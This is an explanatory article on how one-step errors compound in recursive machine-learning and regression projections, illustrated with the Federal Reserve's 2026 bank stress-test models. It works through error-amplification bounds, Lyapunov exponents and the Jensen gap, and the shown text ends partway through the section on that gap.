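# Compounding error in recursive machine-learning projections under stress scenarios

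## Stress tests and projections made one step at a time

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would earn and lose in a severe recession, and how much capital it would have left. The estimate covers a couple of years, but many of the models behind it work one quarter at a time. They use the bank's condition this quarter and an assumption about next quarter's economy to predict next quarter's losses or revenue. To reach the end of the second year, the modeller feeds each quarter's output, including any errors, back in as the next quarter's input. The way these errors carry forward is usually called compounding error. It occurs wherever people run a model fitted to data on its own predictions, including in economic forecasting, weather models, and reinforcement learning, where a program plans its actions using a learned model of its surroundings.

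Compounding error is hard to deal with in stress testing because the conditions are deliberately unlike most of the data and nobody ever sees the true outcome.

### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs a stress test every year on banks with at least $100 billion in assets. In 2026, 32 banks took part, up from 22 the year before, mainly because the less complex banks generally take part only every other year (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test starts from balance sheets at the end of 2025 and projects nine quarters ahead, to the first quarter of 2028.

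The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) specifies the recession in advance, with a value for each of 28 variables in every quarter. Share prices fall about 58% in the first three quarters. Unemployment climbs from 4.5% at the end of 2025 to a peak of 10% in the third quarter of 2027, the seventh quarter of the test. House prices fall 30% and commercial property prices fall 39%.

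Under those conditions, the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects total losses of $708 billion, including $625 billion of loan losses. The loan losses equal 6.9% of average loan balances over the nine quarters, but the rate varies widely by loan type, with 1.5% on domestic first mortgages and 17.1% on credit cards. The banks' combined capital ratio (common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets) falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% and ends at 12.7%. The group's pre-tax income is $1.2 billion, the difference between $719 billion of revenue net of expenses and about $718 billion of provisions and losses. A 1% error in that net revenue figure would change pre-tax income by about $7 billion, so fairly small modelling errors can matter.

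They also matter to the banks, because the Fed uses the results, in part, to set how much capital each large bank must hold. In February 2026, however, the Fed's Board voted to keep the current stress-test-related requirements until it had considered public feedback on its models and scenarios.

The Federal Reserve states repeatedly that the scenario is hypothetical and not a forecast. This is the main difficulty in judging the projection, because if unemployment does not reach 10% in late 2027, there will be no actual losses to compare with the projected ones. Even a real recession would take a different path through those 28 variables, so the comparison would mix errors in the model with differences in the economy. The projection can therefore be checked only on past data, which leaves the question of which checks on past data are informative.

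### One-step models, rollouts and direct forecasts

A *one-step model* is a learned function that predicts the next period from the current state and the next value of the scenario. "Learned" here covers any function whose coefficients come from data, so an ordinary regression counts as much as a neural network. The *state* is the set of variables the model carries from one period to the next, such as the latest loss rates. The *scenario path* is the prescribed future course of outside variables, such as unemployment. When a modeller feeds the model its own predictions over several periods, the result is a *rollout*; economists call it a recursive or iterated forecast. With ŝ for a predicted state, x for the scenario and f for the one-step model, a rollout is

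ŝ₁ = f(s₀, x₁), ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, x₂), …, ŝ_h = f(ŝ_(h−1), x_h)

where h, the *horizon*, is the number of steps ahead. Only s₀ is an observed state. A *direct forecast* avoids the chain: it comes from a model trained for one particular horizon, with no predictions fed back. The price is that nine quarters may need nine models, or at least several.

There are two ways to score a one-step model on history, and they can give very different impressions. In the first, the tester supplies the true state at every date and records how far the model misses the following quarter. The largest miss is the *one-step error*, ε. In the second, the tester supplies the true state only at the start, and the model runs on its own outputs for nine quarters, with historical values of variables such as the unemployment rate serving as the scenario. Only the second resembles a stress test. A model can do very well on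 the first because each new true state removes the previous quarter's mistake, which doesn't happen in a real projection.

The Federal Reserve uses both tests based on observed past values and tests based on rollouts, according to its *Pre-Provision Net Revenue (PPNR) Model* (2025). To decide whether a revenue model should include recent values of the quantity it predicts, the Fed fits the regression with and without them and compares the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients. This comparison uses observed past values. To choose which economic variables to add, the Fed measures error nine quarters ahead on data outside the estimation sample, and adds a variable only if it cuts that error by at least 5%. For a model with lagged values, a nine-quarter forecast is a rollout.

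The Fed also refits each candidate at starting points from mid-2010 to the end of 2018 and rejects variables that make the nine-quarter predictions less stable. Most of those runs cover a long expansion, and only the last few reach the 2020 recession. The Fed examines recessions and the 2008 crisis separately, but there it measures fit on the same data used to estimate the coefficients, which is a weaker test.

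### What the Fed's models carry from quarter to quarter

Error can compound only in a model that updates its state with its own output. The Federal Reserve ran the 2026 stress test on its 2025 models, with a few exceptions, and its *Descriptions of Supervisory Models* contain enough detail to tell which models do this.

The Fed models 23 revenue and expense items, such as interest income on loans, trading revenue and staff pay. For 15 of them, the equation includes the item's average over the previous four quarters, measured as a ratio to a balance such as total loans. For a sixteenth item, trading revenue, only the equations for large banks include this average. In the first projected quarter, the average contains four observed values. In the second, it contains three observed values and one prediction, and from the fifth quarter onward it contains only predictions. The Fed includes the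 term because bank revenues and expenses are persistent and recent values improve the forecast. It averages over a year to reduce seasonal swings. Each equation also contains terms for the bank's own long-run and recent seven-year averages, which pull the projection back towards that bank's normal level if the economy stays unchanged.

The other seven items have no such feedback. Two are projected by regressions on economic variables alone. Three are calculated from contract terms or interest rates. For example, interest on overnight lending between banks tracks short-term rates so closely that the Fed multiplies the balance by the scenario's three-month Treasury rate. The last two are miscellaneous income and miscellaneous expense. The Fed found no clear and stable link between these and the economy, so it holds each constant at its median over the past eight quarters, which avoids compounding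 errors but leaves the projection unable to respond to a recession.

The Fed calculates most loan losses by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan the bank fails to recover, and the amount owed. For some portfolios, it instead models the net charge-off rate, which is the share of balances written off, less recoveries.

| Loan type | What enters the next quarter's projection | Does a prediction feed back? |
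|---|---|---|
| First mortgages and home equity | The loan's payment status at the end of the previous quarter | Yes |
| Corporate loans | A starting default probability plus scenario-driven changes; the previous loss on default | Yes |
| Domestic small-business, student and other consumer loans; business cards | The previous quarter's net charge-off rate | Yes |
| International cards | The previous quarter's delinquency and charge-off rates | Yes |
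| Commercial property | Loan age, loan terms and scenario variables | Only through which loans have already defaulted |
| Domestic consumer credit cards | Account details and unemployment, in separate equations by horizon | Apparently not, beyond closing defaulted accounts |
| Farm loans and several small international portfolios | A fixed loss rate from historical data | No |

The mortgage models carry each loan's state from one quarter to the next. A loan is current, impaired, in default or paid off, and five equations give the probabilities of moving between these states in a single quarter. Impaired loans can recover, but default and payoff are final. The charge-off models for student and small-business loans similarly carry forward one number for each group of loans, and are the closest of the Fed's models to a textbook one-step model.

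Errors also carry forward in projections for corporate loans, though less obviously. The equation predicts only the *change* in the default probability, from changes in the economy, and does not use the probability's current level. But the level in any quarter is the starting value plus all the changes so far, so a mistake in the first quarter's change stays in the level, at the same size, for all nine quarters.

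Of the Fed's models, the domestic credit-card model comes closest to a direct forecast. It uses separate default equations for the first quarter, the second and third quarters, and the fourth through ninth quarters, on the grounds that the relationship between default and its causes varies with the horizon. This is a large exception, since credit cards account for $203 billion of the $625 billion in loan losses.

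The card projections avoid feedback, but they are still not safe from error. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) discloses that the bank-card model had not been re-estimated since before 2020 and that the supervisory card data used to calibrate it begin in June 2013. National unemployment was about 7.5% then and fell for most of the next six years. The model that projects the largest losses therefore seems to rely on data from a period when national unemployment was never near 10%, although it uses state-level rates, some of which were higher. Adding newer data creates another problem, because the usual link between unemployment and card defaults broke down in 2020 and 2021, partly as a result of government support. The Fed proposes a special term to keep those years from weakening the model's response to unemployment.

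The Federal Reserve's *aggregation models* generally assume that each bank keeps its assets, including its loans, at their current level throughout the projection. This limits how much error can compound, because an error in one quarter's projected losses does not change the size of the loan book in the next quarter, as it could in reality.

The second assumption lengthens the chain of loan projections. The Federal Reserve requires the projected reserve for loan losses to cover the following four quarters of projected losses, so the accounts for quarter nine depend on losses through quarter thirteen, four steps past the reported horizon. This is probably why the scenario runs to early 2029.

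The Fed may soon drop most of the feedback in its revenue models. In December 2024 it announced that it wanted a more transparent test and less volatile capital requirements, and it then put its models out for public comment (Federal Reserve, 2025). The proposed revenue models would replace nearly all the lagged regressions. Ten items would be calculated from the interest rates and maturities of each bank's actual holdings, ten would follow industry-wide paths based on the banks' own projections, and total non-interest expense would be projected from its ratio to revenue. Two simple regressions on current interest rates would remain.

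The Federal Reserve objects to the lagged term because dependence on recent performance makes projections volatile. This sensitivity to the starting point is related to compounding error but distinct from it. The Fed judged that the 2025 regressions had generally forecast well, so its proposal is not a finding that the old rollouts had gone badly wrong.

### How far machine learning has got

The revenue and loan models described above are mostly regressions, with some calculators and medians, and few people would call them machine learning. The same seems true in Europe. In *Learning probability of default and stress testing*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), Nocciola and Scaglioni describe machine learning as "largely absent from stress-testing toolkits" at central banks and supervisors. Among these toolkits they include the ECB's own set of models for checking banks'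 projections, which predicts corporate defaults by sector using a statistical model of the whole range of outcomes and no machine-learning algorithm.

Nocciola and Scaglioni propose a random forest, a method that averages the answers of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. It predicts whether a firm will default from the firm's accounts and economic conditions, and it responds more strongly to adverse scenarios than a standard regression does. They train the forest to predict default a set number of quarters ahead, which makes it a direct forecast, and in their tests on later data they freeze each firm's accounts at the date of the forecast, so no predictions are fed back into the model. Because the frozen accounts become outdated, they stop those tests at four quarters, less than half the length of the Fed's projection. They point out that a model with lagged outcomes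 can update itself as it goes. A modeller who replaces a regression with a forest therefore still has to choose between feeding predictions back and letting the inputs age.

How much banks use machine learning in their own stress tests is harder to establish, because they mostly keep their internal models confidential. Nocciola and Scaglioni review a study of 12 million European mortgages in which tree-based models forecast defaults better than traditional methods. But a stress test has to project defaults through a prescribed recession rather than forecast them under ordinary conditions, and Nocciola and Scaglioni describe academic work combining machine learning with stress testing as scant. Banks' use of machine learning could become a more pressing issue for supervisors if the Federal Reserve adopts its proposed revenue models, because the banks' own projections would then become an input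 to the official test, whatever methods produced them. The Fed intends to monitor those projections and the internal models that generate them.

Compounding error is already a problem, because it comes from feeding predictions back into a model and the Fed's regressions do that. A more flexible learner changes the shape of the function f, which changes the size of the errors and how easy they are to foresee.

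### A loan-loss example

A single equation is enough to show most of what can happen. Let y be a portfolio's loan losses in one quarter, in percent of balances, and let

next y = c + βy + γ × unemployment + noise

Here c is a constant, β is the share of this quarter's loss rate that persists into the next, and γ is the rise in the loss rate for each additional percentage point of unemployment. The noise is the unpredictable part of the loss rate. The state is only y. The scenario path is the unemployment rate, which starts at 4.5% and reaches 10% by the seventh quarter, and the rollout has nine steps. The Fed's charge-off equation for student and small-business loans has the same components, except that it treats different risk groups separately.

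Suppose the model's one-step error is 0.05 percentage points. If it is given the true loss rate for this quarter, its prediction for the next quarter will be off by at most 0.05 points, ignoring noise. The 6.9% loss rate in the 2026 test averages about 0.77% a quarter, so most banks would probably be pleased with this model.

If the projected loss rate is 0.05 percentage points too low in each of the nine quarters, with no feedback, the cumulative loss rate is 0.45 points too low. On the roughly $9 trillion of loans in the 2026 test, that is about $41 billion, or a third of a percentage point of risk-weighted assets before tax. The capital ratio falls by 1.6 points in that test. Feedback adds to the error whenever β is positive, because the second quarter's projection starts from a loss rate that is already too low.

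The total error of such a rollout has three sources. The first is amplified one-step error, the accumulation of small misses that each carry through β into every later quarter. The second is the Jensen gap, a bias that arises when the modeller rolls a single average state forward through a curved model instead of the whole spread of possible states. The straight-line equation above does not have this bias. The third is that the one-step error can itself grow. A model that misses by no more than 0.05 points in ordinary quarters may miss by far more at 10% unemployment if that lies outside the *training support*, the region of states and scenario values that the training data cover.

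## How a one-step error grows when predictions are fed back

Each quarter of a rollout adds a new error to what remains of the earlier ones. How much remains depends on how strongly the model's prediction responds to its starting point. The *Lipschitz constant*, L, measures this response as the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If L is 0.85 and two portfolios start with loss rates 0.10 points apart, their predicted loss rates a quarter later will be at most 0.085 points apart, given the same unemployment rate. L and the one-step error ε together give an upper bound on the error of the whole rollout.

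### The recursion

Let s_h be the true state after h steps, ŝ_h the predicted state, and e_h the distance between them. The learned model is f, as before. Let g be the true rule that takes the world from one quarter to the next, leaving out noise for now. Both depend on the same scenario value x, so the error after the next step is

e_(h+1) = |f(ŝ_h, x) − g(s_h, x)|

Now subtract and add f(s_h, x), the prediction that the model would have made from the true state. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

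e_(h+1) ≤ |f(s_h, x) − g(s_h, x)| + |f(ŝ_h, x) − f(s_h, x)|

The difference between f(s_h, x) and g(s_h, x) is the model's miss when it has the correct state, which is at most ε. The difference between f(ŝ_h, x) and f(s_h, x) is the gap between two predictions by the same model from states e_h apart, which is at most L·e_h. Therefore

e_(h+1) ≤ ε + L·e_h

A rollout starts from an observed state, so e_0 = 0, and the rest is substitution:

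e_1 ≤ ε

e_2 ≤ ε + L·ε = ε(1 + L)

e_3 ≤ ε + L·ε(1 + L) = ε(1 + L + L²)

e_h ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)) = ε·Γ_h

The sum Γ_h, called the *amplification factor*, equals (L^h − 1)/(L − 1), or h when L is 1. If the starting state is wrong by e_0, that error passes through all h steps and adds L^h·e_0 to the bound. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) includes this term in its proof.

When L is below 1, the inherited error shrinks each quarter, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). When L equals 1, the inherited error stays the same size, and the bound rises by ε each quarter. When L is above 1, the inherited error grows, and the bound is eventually multiplied by about L each quarter.

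The error can also be split by subtracting and adding g(ŝ_h, x) instead of f(s_h, x). This gives the same recursion, but with the true system's Lipschitz constant in place of the model's. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, proves the bound this way. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) points out that ε must then bound the model's one-step errors at the predicted states rather than along the true path.

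The usual one-step test on history measures errors at true states, so it supports only the version of the bound that uses the model's own L. Some models, such as random forests, have no finite L. A forest's prediction jumps whenever an input crosses one of its trees' thresholds, so two almost identical states can lead to clearly different predictions. For a forest, the modeller has to use the other version, which requires the true system's L, which nobody observes, and errors at predicted states, for which history mostly has no outcomes.

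### Loan losses over nine quarters

In the loan-loss equation, next y = c + βy + γ × unemployment, the state is one number and L is β. The table assumes that the model makes a one-step error of 0.05 percentage points in the same direction every quarter.

| β | Γ after 3 quarters | Γ after 5 | Γ after 9 | Limit of Γ | Error in quarter nine (points) | Error in nine-quarter total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
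| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 0.26 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 1.05 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 11.0 | none | 0.55 | 2.58 |

With β = 0.85, the errors add up to 1.55 percentage points over the nine quarters, compared with 0.45 without feedback. On the loans in the Fed's 2026 test, that is roughly $140 billion instead of $41 billion, or more than a percentage point of risk-weighted assets before tax.

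Over nine quarters, raising L from 0.5 to 0.85 increases the accumulated error by about the same proportion as raising it from 0.85 to 1.05. The boundary at L = 1 is important for very long rollouts, but over the horizon of a stress test, even a stable portfolio can multiply a small error by five if it is persistent. In the Fed's corporate-loan projections, an error keeps its size from quarter to quarter, so L = 1 and Γ equals h.

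A modeller would rarely keep a regression with β = 1.05, because it implies that losses grow without limit even in a steady economy. A more flexible model is harder to inspect. It can be stable over most of its range and still have a slope above 1 at some loss rates, perhaps ones that only a severe scenario reaches.

### When the error and the amplification vary by quarter

A single ε and a single L describe the worst quarter and apply it to all nine. The derivation does not need this. If the model's largest miss in step h is ε_h, and step h stretches distances by at most L_h, the same substitutions give

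e_h ≤ ε_h + L_h·ε_(h−1) + L_h·L_(h−1)·ε_(h−2) + …

so each miss counts in proportion to the product of the factors that come after it. This form suits stress tests better, because the scenario is mild at the start and severe later.

Whether an early or a late error matters more depends on whether the modeller needs the final loss rate or the cumulative loss. Suppose β is 0.85 and the model misses by 0.20 points in one quarter only. A miss in quarter one shrinks to 0.05 points by quarter nine, while a miss in quarter seven, when unemployment peaks in the 2026 scenario, is still 0.14 points, so the late miss distorts the final loss rate more. But the early miss affects all nine quarters and puts the cumulative loss off by 1.02 points, compared with 0.51 for the late one.

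Many models use data from more than one past quarter. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, derive an error bound for language models, which use all their previous output to produce each step of an answer. An early mistake can affect the last step directly or through any of the steps between, so the paper's amplification factor is found by multiplying the effects along each route and adding the results.

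The same calculation applies to the Fed's revenue regressions, which use an average of the past four quarters. With an illustrative coefficient of 0.85, a new error of ε each quarter adds up to 5.1ε by quarter nine if the coefficient multiplies only last quarter's value, but to 3.2ε if it multiplies the four-quarter average. Averaging slows the growth because each new error enters at a quarter of its weight and takes a year to count in full. Both versions eventually approach 6.7ε, but a nine-quarter test ends well before then.

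### Random systems

Loan losses are partly a matter of chance, so a model may predict a whole distribution of next states instead of a single one. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the bound to this case. They first need a way to measure how far apart two distributions are, and they choose the *Wasserstein distance*. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other, using the most economical plan. Formally, it is

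W(μ₁, μ₂) = the smallest possible average of d(s₁, s₂)

where d is the distance between states, s₁ has distribution μ₁, s₂ has distribution μ₂, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them.

Suppose next quarter's true loss rate is equally likely to be 0.60% or 1.00%, and the model predicts 0.65% or 0.95% with equal chance. Each half of the probability has to move 0.05 percentage points, so W is 0.05. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, and the total variation distance is at its maximum of 1, because the two distributions have no value in common. Both measures would have the same values if the model had predicted 5% or 9%, so they don't distinguish a small error from a large one here. Asadi and colleagues show this with a similar example.

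The theorem assumes that, from every state and for every action, the model's distribution for the next state lies within a Wasserstein distance Δ of the true one. For any fixed sequence of actions, the distance after n steps is then at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

where K is the smaller of two Lipschitz constants, the learned model's and the true system's. In a stress test the scenario path plays the part of the actions. So this is εΓ_n again, with Wasserstein distances in place of ordinary ones.

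The smaller constant suffices because the error can be split in two ways. Inserting the model's prediction from the true state gives an upper bound with the model's constant, and inserting the true outcome from the predicted state gives an upper bound with the true system's constant. Since Δ bounds the one-step error at every state, both bounds hold, and the error cannot exceed the lower one.

In practice, a larger Δ offsets part of the benefit of a smaller K. Suppose true losses persist at 0.85 and the model has learned 1.05. The theorem then appears to allow a factor of 5.1 instead of 11.0. But because the model's slope is wrong, its one-step error changes by 0.2 points for every point of loss rate, and Δ has to be large enough to cover every loss rate considered.

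The theorem also uses the worst case when the system is random. Asadi and colleagues represent a random system as a set of ordinary functions, one of which is drawn at each step, and the learned model's constant K is the largest constant of any function in the set. If losses follow a calm rule in 99 quarters out of 100 and double in the hundredth, K is 2.

Two distributions within a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 have averages within 0.05 of each other, so the theorem limits the error in expected losses, but only for a model that carries the whole distribution forward. Most stress-test rollouts carry only a single average state, which introduces the Jensen gap, the difference between the average of the model's predictions across all states and its prediction for the average state.

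### An inequality for stress tests

Wang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Machine Learning for Stress Testing*, adapt the argument to credit losses. They start from a panel of N borrowers, roll each borrower forward along a prescribed macroeconomic path, and average the predicted losses. With high probability, the error in that average after h steps is at most

ε·Γ_h + |b_h| + sampling noise

The first term is the learner's amplified error. The Jensen gap, b_h, is zero if the true one-step relationship is a straight line. The sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so for 5,000 borrowers it is about a seventieth of the spread between individual borrowers. This assumes that borrowers' random shocks are independent given the economy's path. A shock that hits many borrowers together and that the macroeconomic variable does not capture would not average out this way.

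What needs a closer look is the constant inside Γ_h. Wang and colleagues build the sum from

ρ = L_u(1 + L_m)

in place of L. L_m is the Lipschitz constant of the true average loss as a function of the state. L_u belongs to the *state update*, the bookkeeping rule that forms the next state from the old state and the new loss. Their proof says that the error in the next state is at most L_u times the sum of the old state's error and the new loss's error. The new loss's error is in turn at most ε plus L_m times the old state's error. Combining them multiplies the state's error by L_u(1 + L_m) at each step.

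When the state contains the latest loss, as in every example so far, the update copies the new loss into the state. Two runs whose new losses differ by 0.1 then have states that differ by at least 0.1. L_u is therefore at least 1, and ρ is at least 1 + L_m, which is above 1 for any portfolio whose losses persist at all, even if they fade quickly.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the state contains the latest loss and the one before it. Yet they set ρ = |β₁|, where β₁ is the share of one month's loss that carries into the next, and treat β₁ = 0.5 as a case in which errors shrink. The general formula gives a ρ of at least 1.5 for that case. Over nine steps, Γ is about 75 when ρ = 1.5 and about 2 when ρ = 0.5.

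The smaller figure is correct for the simulated process. The general formula counts an old error twice, once in a state that carries over in full and again through its effect on the predicted new loss. In the simulation, each new loss replaces the old one, so only the newest loss affects the next prediction.

The theorem still holds because it does not fix the units for distances between states. If the state's copy of the latest loss is weighted by a tenth and the loss before it by a hundredth, L_u falls to 0.1, L_m rises to 5, and ρ is 0.6. Still smaller weights can bring ρ arbitrarily close to 0.5. The choice ρ = |β₁| is therefore defensible, but it does not come from putting ordinary loss rates into the formula.

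Wang and colleagues recommend rollouts when ρ is below 1, and direct forecasts beyond some horizon when it is above 1. A bank that calculated ρ from ordinary loss rates would be badly misled, because ρ would be above 1 for every model with a lagged loss, including models whose errors die out within a year. For a linear model, it is safer to skip ρ and trace an error through the equation quarter by quarter, as with the four-quarter average above.

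### The simulation

Wang and colleagues test the inequality on 5,000 artificial borrowers over 72 months, using the first 60 months for training and the last 12 for the rollout. Each month's loss is a linear function of the previous month's loss, a macroeconomic variable and a characteristic of the borrower, plus noise. The macroeconomic variable equals 90% of its value in the previous month plus a random shock. They train Extra-Trees, a relative of the random forest that chooses its thresholds partly at random, with 200 trees, and run each setting ten times. The results after twelve months for the two settings with ρ below 1 are as follows.

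| ρ, taken as β₁ | One-step error ε | Γ after 12 months | Bound | Actual error | Bound ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.121 | 2.0 | 0.242 | 0.026 | 9.3 |
| 0.85 | 0.227 | 5.7 | 1.299 | 0.236 | 5.5 |

With ρ = 1.5 in the top row, the bound would have been about 31, more than a thousand times the actual error. The result was very different in a setting with ρ = 1.05, mostly because the trees were predicting far outside their training data. Wang and colleagues also repeat the exercise with actual US unemployment from 2000 to 2023 as the macroeconomic variable, and find bounds of 0.255 and 1.304, compared with actual errors of 0.071 and 0.435.

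They present these results as confirmation of the inequality. But the true process is a straight line with slope β₁, and they measure ε along the rollout itself, so the bound follows from arithmetic, apart from a little sampling noise. A bank could not measure ε this way because, outside a simulation, the true average loss at each predicted state is unknown.

After twelve months of feeding predictions back with β₁ = 0.85, the average loss was off by about as much as the model's worst one-step error. With β₁ = 0.5, it was off by about a fifth as much.

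### Why bounds are loose

Part of the gap in the simulation arises because ε covers the largest error for any borrower in any month, while the actual error is measured on the mean over 5,000 borrowers. Overestimates and underestimates offset each other in that mean.

One-step errors can also offset each other over time. If they were independent from quarter to quarter, with a typical size of ε and no preferred direction, their squares would add up instead of their sizes. The typical error after nine quarters would then be ε√(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L¹⁶). This is 1.8ε for L = 0.85, compared with a bound of 5.1ε, and 3ε for L = 1, compared with a bound of 9ε.

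One-step errors are unlikely to cancel in a stress test. If a model underestimates how losses respond to unemployment, its predictions will be too low in every quarter with high unemployment. Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for a linear system when the model has the right slope and misses by a constant. In the loan-loss equation, this is a regression with the wrong value of c, which is an ordinary error.

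When the state has more than one variable, the growth of an error also depends on its direction. Suppose two unconnected portfolios have persistence 0.5 and 1.05. L for the pair is 1.05, so the nine-quarter bound is 11.0ε, but if the model's errors are all in the first portfolio, the total error stays below 2ε. The bound assumes that every one-step error points in the fastest-growing direction, and in large models errors can point in many directions.

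Bounds of this kind can be very loose. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to carry out graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, in up to six steps. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, their upper bound on the gap in loss was about 8 times the actual gap. For a Llama and a Gemma model of similar size, it was between 100,000 and a million times the actual gap. In all three models the bound and the error rose together as the steps accumulated, so the bound may still be of some use as a relative measure.

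Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models that predict how a network, such as a set of software tools that call one another, will change. They estimated the error amplification per step for seven network shapes with 50 nodes each. The estimates ranged from 8.7 for a simple chain to 224.9 for a network in which every node links to every other. The median error barely grew between steps 4 and 32 for any shape, although amplification of 8.7 per step could multiply an error by about 10³⁰ over 32 steps. The fully connected network, which had the highest estimate, ended with the lowest median error.

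Some individual rollouts did blow up, including all three on a type of network with a middling estimate of 24.3. Song and Cai find that higher estimates tend to go with faster error growth across their runs, but the estimates are too far off to show how far ahead a projection can be trusted. Part of the excess probably comes from calculating the estimate with the raw table of connections. The paper's basic model rescales that table first, so that well-connected nodes do not dominate the rest.

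### Local growth and Lyapunov exponents

A modeller can measure how errors grow instead of assuming the worst case. The *Jacobian* of a one-step model is a table of the rates at which each predicted variable changes with each input variable. It shows how one step from a given state changes the size and direction of a small error. Multiplying the Jacobians at successive steps shows how a small error changes along the whole path.

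Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, write the rollout error in exactly this form: the newest one-step miss, plus every earlier miss multiplied by all the Jacobians since. They then simplify it to

error after k steps ≈ ‖ε‖ × (a^k − 1)/(a − 1)

which is the amplification factor again, with a measured local value a in place of L. Here a is the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue, its growth factor along a direction that the step does not turn, and ‖ε‖ is the measured size of the one-step miss. Both come from the starting state, so the modeller gets the estimate before running a rollout.

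Ainslie and colleagues tested the formula on 29 neural networks that imitate the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard small example of chaotic waves. It predicted the error after ten steps well for 24 of them. They acknowledge that this support is weaker than it seems, because a, the factor by which existing error grows at each step, was about 1.0002 in those models. At that rate, the error after ten steps is 10.009 times the one-step error, so the test mainly confirms that ten small errors add up to ten times one error.

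Two other networks, which predict the next state directly instead of its rate of change, also amplified errors. Their largest eigenvalues were about 1.05, and their errors stopped growing linearly after about 10 steps in one network and 100 in the other.

Whether an amplification of 5% per step is too much depends on how fast the real system amplifies small differences, which is measured by its leading *Lyapunov exponent*, λ. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance apart, the gap between them behaves like e^(λt), where λ is the gap's long-run average growth rate. A positive λ usually indicates chaos. For the wave equation, λ is around 0.1 per unit of time, while the two networks amplified errors at rates of 48 and 60, so most of their error growth came from the networks rather than the equation.

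*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) notes that when the exponent λ is positive, a model with time step Δt must have an L of at least e^(λΔt) to reproduce a chaotic system faithfully. No training method can therefore remove the geometric growth altogether. In weather forecasting, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates the effective exponent from the slope of a model's log error against lead time.

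For the loan-loss equation, λ is the natural logarithm of β. When β = 0.85, λ is −0.16 per quarter and an error halves in a little over four quarters. When β = 1.05, λ is +0.05 and an error takes about fourteen quarters to double, which is longer than the nine-quarter test. Bank losses are probably not chaotic in the way weather is, so the long-run exponent is less useful to a stress tester than the error growth over those nine quarters.

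The largest eigenvalue can understate error growth over a short horizon, because some errors grow for a few steps even when all of them eventually fade. Weather forecasters instead look for the *leading singular vector*, the starting error that grows most over a chosen period. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) calculates it for learned weather models and explains that random errors come to lie in growing directions because their shrinking parts die away and their growing parts remain. A modeller therefore has less reason to assume that errors will stay harmless over a longer rollout.

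Local measurements of error growth depend on where the modeller takes them. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (Biswas, 2026) compared five kinds of network on chaotic systems, including an LSTM, which keeps an internal memory of earlier inputs. At true states of two simulated fluid-like systems, the LSTM's Jacobians had median growth factors below 1, so it seemed to damp errors. Biswas then made a copy of the LSTM with a slightly changed state and ran both on their own predictions. The gap between them grew at one of the fastest rates among the five networks.

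Biswas attributes this to drift. The LSTM made fairly large one-step errors, which took the rollout to states where the LSTM behaved differently. Its memory may also have contributed, because it carries errors forward and the one-step Jacobian leaves it out.

*Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) isolates the effect of drift in Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere. It estimates the 20 leading Lyapunov exponents of five learned models twice, once with each model's Jacobians along its own rollout and once with its Jacobians along the true path. Using the true path cut the squared error of the estimates by between 89% and 99.7%, which suggests that most of the error came from rollouts drifting off the true path rather than from inaccurate Jacobians.

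A stress test has no true path, so it makes sense to measure error growth along the projected one. Wang and colleagues suggest a simple check that also works for models without usable slopes, such as forests. It changes the state slightly at points along the rollout and tests whether later predictions move by more than that change. This measures the model's sensitivity, but not whether real losses depend on their earlier values to the same degree. The Fed's fixed median for miscellaneous income has an L of zero, so it would pass no matter how far that income fell in a recession.

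## The bias from rolling an average forward

The Jensen gap, the bias from carrying only an average state through a curved model, can arise even when the one-step model is perfect. Future losses are partly random, so a known starting state still leads to a range of possible states one quarter later.

If next quarter's loss rate depends on this quarter's through the curve f(y) = 1.28 + 0.6y + 0.02y², and this quarter's rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, then next quarter's rate will be either 2.56% or 5.60%, which average 4.08%. Applying the curve to this quarter's average rate of 4% gives 4.00%, which understates next quarter's expected rate by 0.08 percentage points. By *Jensen's inequality*, when a curve bends upwards, the average of its outputs is at least as large as its output at the average input. The inequality reverses when the curve bends downwards, and the two are equal for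 a straight line.

Thresholds can make the difference much larger. *An extendable, integrated, and dynamic approach to forecasting and stress-testing credit risk* (Muller, Botha and Beyers, 2026) describes a simulated stress test in which a loan defaults once it is three payments behind. If one borrower in ten is three payments behind and the rest are up to date, the average borrower is 0.3 payments behind. A modeller who applies the threshold to that average will find no defaults, although a tenth of the loans have defaulted.

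### How the gap builds up

Suppose next quarter's loss is f(y) + noise, where y is this quarter's loss and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that the modeller knows f exactly. (f also depends on the scenario value, but the notation omits it because it is fixed in advance.) The first-quarter prediction is unbiased because the starting state is known. For the second quarter, the rollout applies f to its own first-quarter prediction, while the true average loss is the average of f over all the states the first quarter's noise could have produced.

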